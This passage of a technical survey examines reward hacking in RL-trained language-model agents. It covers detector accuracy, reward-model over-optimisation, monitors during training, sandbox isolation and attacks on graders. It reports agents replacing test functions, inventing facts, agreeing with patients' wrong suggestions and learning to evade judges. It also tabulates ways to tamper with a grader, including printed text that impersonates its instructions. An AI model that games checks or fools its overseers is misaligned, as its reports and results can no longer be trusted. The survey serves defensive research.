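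With one prompt, a monitor with 8 billion parameters caught 4 of the 14 cheating attempts and flagged no honest failures. With another prompt, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was much better at the task, caught 9 and flagged one honest failure. Kezendirane also estimates the probability that each monitor rates a random cheat as more suspicious than a random honest failure with an inflated score. The estimate was 0.64 for the small monitor and 0.80 for Gemini, but with so few cheats, Gemini's true probability could plausibly be anywhere between 0.66 and 0.93.

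Two fixed rules, one for each known trick, beat both monitors, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm. The main reason to add a learned overseer is therefore to catch tricks that nobody has written a rule for. However, Gemini flagged none of 25 further rollouts in which a scripted agent inflated its score by completing extra orders that were not part of the task, a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. In a smaller test of the same trick, Gemini had usually described the action correctly but classified the rollout as an unfinished task.

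The small monitor flagged all 25 when it saw the full record, but its explanations described actions that never happened, so this success is hard to trust. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection* reports a failure similar to Gemini's, in which detectors often classified degenerate solutions as poor engineering, even after a more explicit prompt. Language models can apply a description of cheating to new code fairly well, but they are much less reliable at recognising a new kind of cheating.

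### How many flags are right

Suppose 10,000 submissions pass the tests and 5 percent of them are cheats. A detector catches 95 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest submissions. It catches 475 of the 500 cheats, but it also flags 190 of the 9,500 honest submissions. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{475}{475 + 190} \approx 71\%$$

The detector makes few mistakes on either cheats or honest submissions, but almost three in ten of its flags are wrong because honest submissions outnumber cheats 19 to 1. It is still useful, because discarding everything it flags lowers the share of cheats among the remaining submissions from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent.

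The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common cheating is. *FrogNano* screened 2,499 rollouts with rules that take little compute, which flagged 546. A language-model judge then confirmed 31 of these, or 5.7 percent, as cheats. If those 31 were the only cheats, the rate of cheating was 1.2 percent, and 37 percent of the flags from the detector in the example would be correct at that rate. In *BAITBENCH*, where the tasks contain tempting shortcuts, the judges classified 57 percent of runs as reward hacking. At that rate, 98 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

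*FrogNano* applies rules first and a judge second, so the judge has to check only a fifth of the rollouts, but cheats that the rules miss never reach it.

These calculations assume a fixed set of submissions, but the set changes during training because the overseer's decisions affect which behaviour becomes more common. Suppose the 25 missed cheats in the example are all of one kind, which the detector never recognises. Training makes the other cheats rarer because they earn nothing, while the missed kind earns full reward and becomes more common. If it comes to account for all 500 cheats, the detection rate falls from 95 percent to zero, although the detector has not changed. If each cheat instead had the same random 5 percent chance of escaping detection, training would not favour any kind and the rate would stay at 95 percent.

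In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this selection by training a small model on mathematics problems with a language model as the only judge. Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it first exploited the kind with the highest product. A kind of answer that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time may therefore matter less than one it accepts 30 percent of the time, if the policy produces the second far more often. The judges' overall accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance.

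Lyu and colleagues had to plant these answers in the policy's earlier training, because the original model almost never produced them and control runs without planting showed no exploitation. A flaw in a judge can thus remain harmless for a whole training run. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted cheat is often the only attempt in its group that earns a reward.

### Over-optimising a reward model

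Training a policy too long against an imperfect reward model raises the score the reward model gives while the quality of the work falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration. Its reward model learned to predict an annotator's choices between pairs of game clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In normal training, the annotator kept labelling new clips of the agent's play, up to 6,800 comparisons in all, while the reward model and the policy learned together.

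Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained with continuing feedback, even though they started with a fully trained reward model. The collapse in real scores mentioned earlier occurred in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Lasting reward hacking appeared only with frozen reward models. With continuing feedback, the annotator could mark down an exploit once it became common, and the reward model learned from the correction.

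Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

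They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Two formulas fit the gold score $R$. The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the small reward model rates highest, and the second is for reinforcement learning:

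$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two formulas, but in both, $\alpha$ represents the initial gain and $\beta$ the loss that later overtakes it. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Choosing from more than that yields responses with lower gold scores, although the small reward model rates them higher.

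Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the decline to the reward model having learned from an earlier policy's responses, which the current policy's responses resemble less and less as training continues. Retraining the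 reward model after every update would correct this but takes too many resources.

A less demanding approach is to alternate between updating the reward model and updating the policy, as Ibarz and colleagues did. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that previous such methods for language models collapsed after a certain number of batches, and that a small change to the policy's update rule prevents this.

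Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to improve. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once a policy has moved so far that the data sets the limit, further optimisation brings no real gain and may do harm. More data then helps very slowly, because doubling the gain requires quadrupling $\log M$, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The proof assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others', whereas real reward models can learn about one response from similar ones. Even so, the formula closely fit experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters.

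Over-optimisation also affects language models used as judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a self-improving agent's pass rate with a judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while its precision at finding defects did not change.

### Monitors during training

Wong and colleagues made the most detailed study so far of what happens when overseers influence training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, in three environments where it learned to hack its reward without any prompting or fine-tuning to do so:

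| Environment | Reward | How the model hacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | It wrote its own version of the test function, which replaced the real one |
| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | It agreed with the patient |
| Short biographies | Number of factual claims (counted double), share of true claims and writing quality | It invented facts |

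In this report's terms, the first hack is tampering and the other two are gaming. Each experiment consisted of ten runs with the training data in different orders. The overseers were probes and language-model judges, mainly a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The judge's instructions described reward hacking in general but not the flaw in the environment.

In the programming environment, every run without an overseer ended in reward hacking. Wong and colleagues first subtracted 3 points from the reward whenever the probe or judge flagged a response. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. The models trained with the judge ended up only slightly better at honest programming than before training, and those trained with the probe slightly worse.

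For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that started from the true answer and flipped it at random. A simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy suppressed hacking well, which the rewards help to explain. A hack earned 0.5 points when caught and 3.5 when missed, so on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt earned about 1.25 points, accounting for its chance of success and occasional false alarms. With a monitor that was 70 percent accurate, hacking earned more by the same calculation, 1.4 points to 0.65. Yet even this monitor did at least as well as the real probe and judge, which had higher measured accuracy.

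**Why accuracy before training predicted poorly.** The simulated errors followed no pattern, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. A real overseer tends to make the same mistake on similar responses, and training can make those responses more common. An accuracy test on a fixed dataset counts errors but does not show whether they follow a pattern.

Before training, four judges with different underlying models were 85 to 92 percent accurate on programming responses. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had similar scores, 85.2 and 85.7 percent, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 later solved 19.4 percent of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen but made GLM 5.1 worse.

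Policies can learn to escape detection, even by judges that had no part in their training. In three runs that used the Qwen judge in training, its accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges on the same responses fell by 30 to 34 percent. A second judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, at least when both judges read the same text with the same instructions.

Giving the monitor more influence over the reward reduced hacking, while weak or rare penalties had no effect. But too much influence could make the model stop solving problems. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and weighted at twice the reward for a correct solution, 40 percent of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers, because avoiding the penalty had become more important than solving the problem.

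Easier problems also reduced hacking. The share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from 100 to 60 percent when the model's initial success rate on the problems was 49 percent instead of 20 percent. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that cheating spreads on hard problems. An honest success in the same group reduces a cheat's advantage.

Even when Wong and colleagues discarded every rollout that was a true hack, four of ten runs learned to hack. They counted a rollout as a hack only if it replaced the test function and failed the real tests. Some rollouts replaced the function but also solved the problem, so they stayed in training and made the replacement more common. Designers who discard rollouts therefore need to remove the behaviour that leads to hacking as well as the successful hacks.

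Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds so that they flagged more responses, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or discarded the responses that the probe flagged. The last column compares the rate of hacking with that of unmonitored training, in percentage points:

| Environment | Overseer | Simple version | Improved version |
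|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 |

In the medical environment, both improved overseers reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the flaw, with little or no loss of accuracy. The improved probe did so even though it flagged 48 percent of honest responses in a separate test. That many false alarms would make it useless to a person reviewing flags one by one, but in training a false alarm only means discarding a rollout, so designers can accept many more of them to catch more cheats.

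The biography judge was less successful than the table suggests. Wong and colleagues count a biography as a hack if it makes many claims and fewer than 20 percent of them are true. The improved judge eliminated this extreme behaviour, but only 32 percent of claims were true, compared with 49 percent in training without the flaw. In unmonitored training, the figure was 11 percent.

Every intervention in the study allowed some reward hacking, reduced performance, or both. The study used one small model, which answered without written reasoning. The researchers knew the flaws in advance and used that knowledge to set some of the thresholds, which a designer facing an unknown flaw could not do.

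### Whether the overseer must be stronger

As described earlier, Amodei and colleagues thought the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, while Leike and colleagues expected checking to be easier than doing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) supports the second view. In it, three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. On nearly all problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly.

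That comparison slightly overstates the checkers' ability. A checker that approved every step would be right as often as the steps were, so only accuracy above that level shows any ability to find errors. The errors were also genuine mistakes, made by models that had not trained against the checker.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that as the models that write solutions become stronger, the models that check them catch a smaller share of the errors, presumably because the remaining errors are harder to see. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter checker with GPT-4o helped little on hard problems or when a strong model had written the solutions. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined several weak checkers and got results closer to those of a perfect one. This should work best when the checkers make different mistakes, but the judges in Wong and colleagues'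 study appear to have shared many of theirs.

Evidence from training suggests that a stronger overseer is not enough to prevent hacking. A judge with almost 60 times as many parameters as the policy still failed to stop it from hacking. A stronger policy does not always make over-optimisation worse, either. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion against the same reward model. The reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on mattered more. An overseer can also gain an advantage from information the agent cannot control, such as records from the host machine, provided that the overseer is protected from tampering.

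A learned overseer can also be updated continually, which worked well in the Atari experiments. However, most of the labels in those experiments came from a program that had access to the true game score and could not be fooled. Designers of a system that writes thousands of lines of code have no such score, so they can correct the overseer only after a person or another check has detected the new cheat.

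## Isolation and learned overseers used together

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested isolation and a learned overseer separately and together in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). They trained their agents in REALab, the simulated 3D world in which movable blocks store the reward.

### Four agents in a simulated world

The agent moves around a large room and collects apples before time runs out. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a locked door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

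The reward function sets the distance between two blocks to represent the current reward, and the learning algorithm reads the reward from that distance. An agent that pushes or throws a block therefore changes the reward the algorithm reads. Moving one block corrupts only the next reward, while moving the other corrupts every later reward in the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reward read from the blocks ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

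The researchers represented isolation by passing the true reward directly to the learning algorithm, so moving the blocks no longer changed the agent's reward. The overseer was a neural network trained on labelled episodes with and without tampering. It estimated the probability of tampering, subtracted a proportional penalty from the reward, and ended the episode if the probability exceeded 50 percent.

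| Defences | Episodes with tampering | Mean return (true reward per episode) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78% | 1.0 |
| Detector alone | 84% | 1.2 |
| Isolation alone | 6% | 14.8 |
| Both | 2% | 14.4 |

Isolation accounts for almost all of the improvement. Any effect of the detector alone was too small to measure, because the tampering rate of agents without isolation varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. With isolation, the detector reduced tampering from 6 to 2 percent. The isolated agent had nothing to gain from moving a block, so most of its tampering was probably accidental, and the penalty gave it a reason to avoid the blocks.

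The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it tampered without triggering it in 46 percent of episodes. Agents without a detector moved one block to where they wanted it, while this agent turned back and forth between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time.

Without isolation, tampering raised the observed return to roughly 300 times its normal level, so an agent could gain a lot from even a narrow gap in the detector. The agent could also override the penalty, because the penalty reached the learning algorithm through the same blocks. Uesato and colleagues therefore ended suspicious episodes early. With isolation, the detector may have had the same gap, but an agent gained nothing by exploiting it.

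These results come from two or three training runs per agent in a toy world. The agent also had no boundary to attack, so the 6 percent result assumes perfect isolation, and a real container might do worse. The experiment may also understate the value of an overseer, because the reward function was accurate and there was no gaming for an overseer to catch. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detectors with methods that remove the incentive to tamper, such as their decoupled approval.

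### How developers combine the defences

In November 2026, the company Reflection described how it trained Beam, an open-weight model for coding and other agent tasks, on more than 100 million rollouts. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers first removed later commits and other traces of the solution from the repositories. The system then graded each patch in a separate environment. If the patch passed the tests, a language-model judge checked it for reward hacking, such as altered tests or hard-coded outputs. A flagged patch got the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length.

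The judge reads the final patch but not the steps that led to it. In the date task, it could recognise a line that accepts only 29 February 2024, but it could not distinguish a correct leap-year rule that the agent wrote from one copied from the web, so Beam relies on isolation to prevent copying. The developers also monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of intent to cheat, but do not train the model against them.

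The developers changed both layers during the project. They updated the judge's instructions as the agent found new hacks. They also removed some tasks where hacks had appeared. For terminal tasks, they had an adversarial agent try to earn full reward with an incorrect or incomplete solution, and dropped every task on which it succeeded. The grader for their generated terminal tasks originally ran in the agent's environment, but they separated the two after finding this setup too easy to hack.

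At Beam's scale, if even one rollout in a million contained a hack that passed both the tests and the judge, training would have rewarded about 100 such hacks.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes three layers. The developers prepare each environment so that it contains no solution, check some actions before the agent carries them out, and audit the finished rollouts with rules and language-model judges. They exclude rollouts that the audit confirms as hacks from training. Checking actions is useful where isolation would break the task. For Terminal-Bench, the developers delete the repository's history when the task doesn't need it, and otherwise check the agent's commands before they run. Checking commands is less secure than deleting the history, because a check has to recognise every command that could reveal the answer.

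The *MiMo-V2.6* developers also try to change the agent's behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. After noticing a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments, they had the model review such cases, explain the faulty reasoning, rewrite the step where it went wrong and continue from the task description. They then used the corrected examples as training data. If this makes hacking attempts rarer, isolation and the audits have fewer to stop.

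### Measuring each layer

Several 2026 papers measure one layer at a time. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents that use tools, found that hardening the environment reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The most effective single measure was protecting the boundary around the evaluation, which reduced exploits by 41.5 percent. Restricting file access reduced them by 36.9 percent.

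*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, compares sealed and unsealed sandboxes. In the sealed sandbox, the agent passed 30 of 60 attempts, and the audit found no hacking. With the network open and the repository's history intact, it passed 39 of 60, but 19 of those passes used a loophole. That left only 20 passes without detected hacking, against 30 in the sealed sandbox, which suggests that the agent sometimes looked up answers to tasks it could have solved honestly. Sixty attempts are too few to show that sealing stops all hacking, since a true hacking rate of up to about 5 percent could still produce no cases in a sample that small.

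Isolation does not fix some faults. Zheng and colleagues applied six isolation mechanisms one at a time to a set of benchmark tasks. None helped with graders that award a pass when something goes wrong, or with tests that do not properly check the task. Starting each attempt in a fresh environment removed none of the exposed routes by itself, because a fresh environment can still contain the answers.

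*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives an example of the two defences addressing different faults. In early runs without a sandbox, its agents could read results from earlier evaluations that remained in their workspaces. A clean sandbox would prevent this, but the system also learned to fill its explanations with the judge's preferred terms, which a sandbox could not stop. The judge had agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 percent on the full set of 54 repositories.

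*The Verification Horizon* measures what an overseer adds to a partly isolated environment. Alibaba's Qwen Team had removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access for tasks that did not need it. After these changes, 60 percent of all rollouts passed the tests. The pass rate was only 47 percent for rollouts in which the agent tampered with tests, but 72 percent for those in which it retrieved parts of the solution. These are correlations, and agents may tamper mostly when they are already failing. Still, they suggest that under this isolation, tampering no longer helped agents pass, but copying from the solution still did.

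The team then added a monitor that searched the record of each rollout for suspicious actions and penalised them during training. An automated reviewer regularly examined new rollouts and added the shortcuts it found to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks after training:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |
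| Passed the tests but flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, while the rate of passes that the monitor didn't flag rose by 20 points. However, the same monitor was used to train the agent and measure the result, so a shortcut missing from its list would count as honest work. Part of the gain may also be due to incomplete isolation, since a stricter firewall could have blocked many of the lookups that the monitor penalised.

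*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) avoids this problem because its judges had no part in training the models whose code they inspected. It added a faster reference and hidden tests to the GPU-kernel benchmark, then used two language models as judges to inspect the submitted code. This audit led to six confirmed hacks that had survived both additions. An overseer can therefore find cheats that a stronger grader accepts, but an audit after the fact does not show whether the judges would remain reliable if used in training.

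### The overseer also needs isolation

In *sudo L7*, the language model GPT-6 Sol grades each attempt. The benchmark's 60 tasks have hidden lists of criteria, 1,287 in total. More than half of the criteria that can fail an attempt concern something other than whether the code works. The grader reads the record of the agent's work, inspects the code and runs it. It treats test results only as evidence, so an agent that rewrites the tests does not automatically pass, and the grader can see the edit.

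This arrangement moves the target. An agent that can no longer profit from changing the tests might still profit from changing the grader's program, the material it reads or the grade it returns. The risk is serious because the grader works in the agent's own container, where it can run the code. The safeguards in *sudo L7* cover all three:

| Target | Possible attack | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's program | Replace it with one that always approves | Compare its digital fingerprint with that of the official release |
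| Material it reads | Print test output that looks like part of the grading instructions | Put tags around the output to mark it as data |
| Material it reads | Leave instruction files for coding agents in the workspace | Make the grader ignore such files |
| Grade it returns | Write a false grade to a file | Take the grade from the grader's own output |

The system also records signs of tampering, such as altered system packages or a reward file that existed before grading began. It copies the criteria into the container only after the agent has stopped.

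The tags are necessary because a language model receives its instructions and the submission as one sequence of text. In the date task, the agent could make the library print a message during the tests saying that the grader had approved every criterion. The tags show the model where the output begins and ends, but they work only if the model treats everything between them as output. They are therefore weaker than a file permission, which the operating system enforces whatever the text contains. Some wordings may still mislead the model, and an agent in training has many chances to find one. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents learned to trick judges by impersonating them.

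An agent with enough access to the container could also defeat the fingerprint check by replacing the program that computes the fingerprint. Designers can avoid this by running the overseer on another machine and sending it only the patch as text. The agent can then influence the overseer only through that text, but the overseer can't run the code. An overseer that has to run code could work in a new sandbox where the patch is reapplied, as tests can.

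Overseers that learn during training may also be open to manipulation by the agent. Reflection and the Qwen Team updated theirs in response to what agents did, so the agent's behaviour influenced its future reward function. Corrections should work this way, but an agent could in principle produce rollouts that mislead the reviewer. A person can reduce this risk by approving each change, though this slows updates.

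### One undetected cheat on a hard task

How much an undetected cheat matters depends on what else happens in its group of attempts. Many training systems subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. Du and colleagues use this method in LEGO-RL. The result is the rollout's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

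$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose an agent attempts a task 16 times, fails honestly 15 times and cheats once without detection. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}/16$, so the cheat's advantage is

$$A = \frac{1 - 1/16}{\sqrt{15}/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$$

If an overseer catches the cheat, the result depends on the reward it then receives:

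| Outcome | Reward of the cheat | Advantage of the cheat | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| Detected, reward set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detected, penalty | −1 | −3.87 | 0.26 |

If the reward is set to zero, the policy learns nothing from the group. A penalty of −1 exactly reverses the push toward cheating, and a penalty of −10 would have the same effect because the standard deviation grows in proportion.

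If an overseer catches a fraction $q$ of such cheats, their average advantage is $(1-q)\sqrt{15}$ when it sets the reward to zero and $(1-2q)\sqrt{15}$ when it applies the penalty. At a detection rate of 90 percent, these averages are 0.39 and −3.10. On average, setting the reward to zero still encourages cheating unless the overseer catches every cheat, while the penalty discourages cheating once the overseer catches more than half. But if the overseer wrongly flags the only honest success in a group, the penalty changes that attempt's advantage from 3.87 to −3.87.

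The cheat's advantage is smaller when other attempts pass. If $k$ of the 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(16-k)/k}$, which is 1 when eight pass and 0.58 when twelve pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the hardest tasks. The division roughly doubles the weight of a group with one success relative to a group with eight. Training needs this extra weight to learn from rare honest successes, but it applies equally to rare cheats.

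Small leaks therefore matter most on tasks the agent cannot solve. Suppose one attempt in a thousand contains an undetected cheat. If the agent never solves the task honestly, about 98.4 percent of groups contain only failures, and the agent learns nothing from them. Almost all the rest contain a single cheat with an advantage of 3.87, so cheating is the only behaviour that training on the task reinforces. If the agent solves the task honestly in half its attempts, the same leak produces one cheat for every 500 honest successes.

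Designers often remove tasks that an agent never passes, but this filter keeps tasks that the agent passes only by cheating. This is one reason the Beam developers used a judge to check successful attempts at terminal tasks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested this reasoning in training. They used the programming environment from Wong and colleagues' monitor study, where a model can replace the test function, and started from a model that cheated in about a quarter of its attempts. The real tests served as a reliable second check. A failed attempt that compiled earned 0.5 points and a passing one earned 3.5, so the penalty that exactly reverses the push toward cheating was −2.5.

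When they checked every passing attempt and gave detected cheats the same reward as failures, cheats still made up 21.1, 1.4 and 8.4 percent of attempts in the last ten steps of three runs. The penalty, by contrast, eliminated cheating in all three. One likely reason for the difference is that an attempt kept its reward if it replaced the test function but also solved the problem, as happened when Wong and colleagues discarded hacks.

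Li and colleagues then limited checks to a third of the passing attempts, with the same penalty. When they checked the groups with the fewest passes first, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order, between 36 and 52 percent of late attempts were cheats, compared with 53 percent without any checks. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also needed only about half as many checks overall, because the number of passing attempts fell as cheating disappeared. But when they could check only a tenth of the passing attempts, more than 40 percent of late attempts were cheats even with this order.

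The experiments support using a resource-intensive overseer mainly on tasks with few successes. But they covered only 40 training steps on small models, and they assumed that the second check was reliable and that its errors did not depend on the agent. Li and colleagues warn that training would push an agent toward any bad behavior the check fails to detect.

### When failure rates multiply

Two layers of defence might seem to multiply each other's protection. If isolation lets through 10 percent of attempted hacks and an overseer misses 10 percent, the calculation gives a combined failure rate of 1 percent. But the general formula is

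$$P(\text{passes both}) = P(\text{passes isolation}) \times P(\text{passes the overseer} \mid \text{passes isolation})$$

The last term is the overseer's failure rate on the hacks that isolation lets through, which may differ greatly from its failure rate on all hacks. Of 1,000 attempted hacks, suppose isolation lets 100 through and the overseer would miss 100:

| Hacks the overseer would miss | Hacks that pass both layers |
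|---|---|
| A random tenth of all hacks | 10 |
| The same 100 that isolation lets through | 100 |
| Only hacks that isolation blocks | 0 |

Each layer alone has the same failure rate in every row, so designers cannot tell how well the combination works by measuring each layer separately. They have to test the overseer on the hacks that get past isolation.

Isolation and learned overseers can fail independently because isolation relies on permissions and overseers rely on judging the work. They are more likely to fail together when they share a component or a source of information. If the same person writes the hidden tests and the overseer's instructions, both may omit the same requirement. If the overseer runs in the agent's container, one flaw may let the agent defeat both the isolation and the overseer.

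Even an unlikely shared flaw can make both layers fail together more often than independent failures do. Suppose each layer independently fails 1 percent of the time, so both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. A shared flaw that an agent can exploit once in 1,000 attempts raises the combined rate to about 11 in 10,000. Improving either layer would then help little until designers removed the flaw, for example by giving the overseer its own machine.

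Two layers that are independent when training begins may not stay independent, because training reinforces whatever passes both. Ward and colleagues show how quickly this can happen when a monitor detects only some kinds of cheating. A language model with 8 billion parameters had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returned both a solution and a test function, which gave it three main ways to cheat. It could replace the test with one that always passed, remove the rule that it must use each number once, or substitute an easier puzzle. The monitor recognised only the first of these.

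Before reinforcement learning, the model replaced the test in 2.0 percent of attempts and removed the rule in 1.6 percent. After training with a penalty for flagged attempts, it never replaced the test but removed the rule in about 26 percent of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A designer who had only the monitor's results would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

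Isolation would have helped here in a way that a larger penalty could not. A grader with its own copy of the test would have stopped replaced tests and missing rules, whether or not the monitor recognised them. The REALab results fit this explanation: the detector failed when tampering was rewarded and helped slightly when it wasn't. But isolation removes this pressure only for the hacks it blocks. If a gaming strategy passes the tests and the overseer never recognises it, training can reinforce it even if the isolation is perfect.

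Ward and colleagues propose keeping the overseer's verdict out of the reward, so that an agent earns no extra reward by escaping the monitor. They add two sets of parameters to the model. Flagged attempts update only one set, which the designers delete after training. In the number puzzle, the model still cheated during training, but deleting those parameters reduced all cheating to nearly zero, including kinds the monitor could not recognise. The method works only if detected and undetected cheating have enough in common inside the model for the deletion to remove both, which may not be true of a hack unlike anything the monitor flags.

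## What passes both isolation and learned overseers

An agent can learn something its designers did not want even when isolation and the learned overseer both work perfectly, for instance because the designers made a mistake.

Suppose the designers believe that every year divisible by four is a leap year. They write a hidden test that requires the date library to accept 29 February 1900, and they give the overseer the same rule. An agent that applies the correct calendar rule rejects the date and fails. If four of 16 attempts follow the designers' rule and twelve follow the correct one, the formula given earlier gives each wrong repair an advantage of $\sqrt{12/4} \approx 1.73$ and each correct one −0.58. Training then makes the agent less likely to apply the correct rule, but the pass rate rises, so the agent appears to be improving.

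Agents already encounter wrong answer keys in training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a case involving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model knew that the published answer to a question was wrong but suspected that giving that answer would still earn the reward. It reasoned, correctly according to N8 Programs, that giving the user the true answer would earn less. An overseer with the same key would have marked the false answer as correct.

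An overseer can catch such errors only if it has some other source of truth. Designers could give it the question without the key, have it work out its own answer, and send disagreements to a person. If several capable agents agree with one another and disagree with the key, it is reasonable to suspect that the key is wrong. This works less well when the overseer learned the same misconception as the designers, such as the common belief that every year divisible by four is a leap year. It hardly works at all for qualities such as readability, which have no objective reference to check against.

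### Graders that have to observe the world

For many tasks outside software, no system can replay the agent's work in a clean sandbox. If a robot's task is to clean a kitchen, nobody can make a fresh copy of the kitchen and apply only the cleaning to it. The grader has to inspect the kitchen where the robot has been working, through sensors that the robot may be able to block, move or spoof.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed an extreme version of this problem. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and an idealised agent's senses. When the world produces an observation $o'$, the agent receives

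$$o = d(o')$$

and the agent itself chooses the function $d$. If its reward arrives as part of the observation, the agent does best by choosing a $d$ that always shows the maximum reward, whatever is happening outside. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a fixed goal would use the box too, because it can make the goal appear to be reached. So would an agent that tries to predict its observations, because the box can make them perfectly predictable. Of the four kinds of agent they considered, only one that seeks knowledge of the world would have no lasting use for the box, since invented observations teach it nothing about the world.

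Neither a protected reward function nor an overseer helps against a delusion box if it relies on the false observations the box produces. Designers can make real sensors harder to fool, for example by mounting cameras out of the robot's reach or sending an inspector at random times. These measures limit how much the agent's actions can influence what the grader sees. They can't eliminate that influence, because the robot has to change the kitchen and the grader has to see the change.

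A user's opinion of an assistant is even harder to protect, because the conversation they rate also shapes that opinion. Designers can't forbid this influence, since a good explanation is supposed to change what someone thinks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback made incorrect answers more convincing without making answers more correct.

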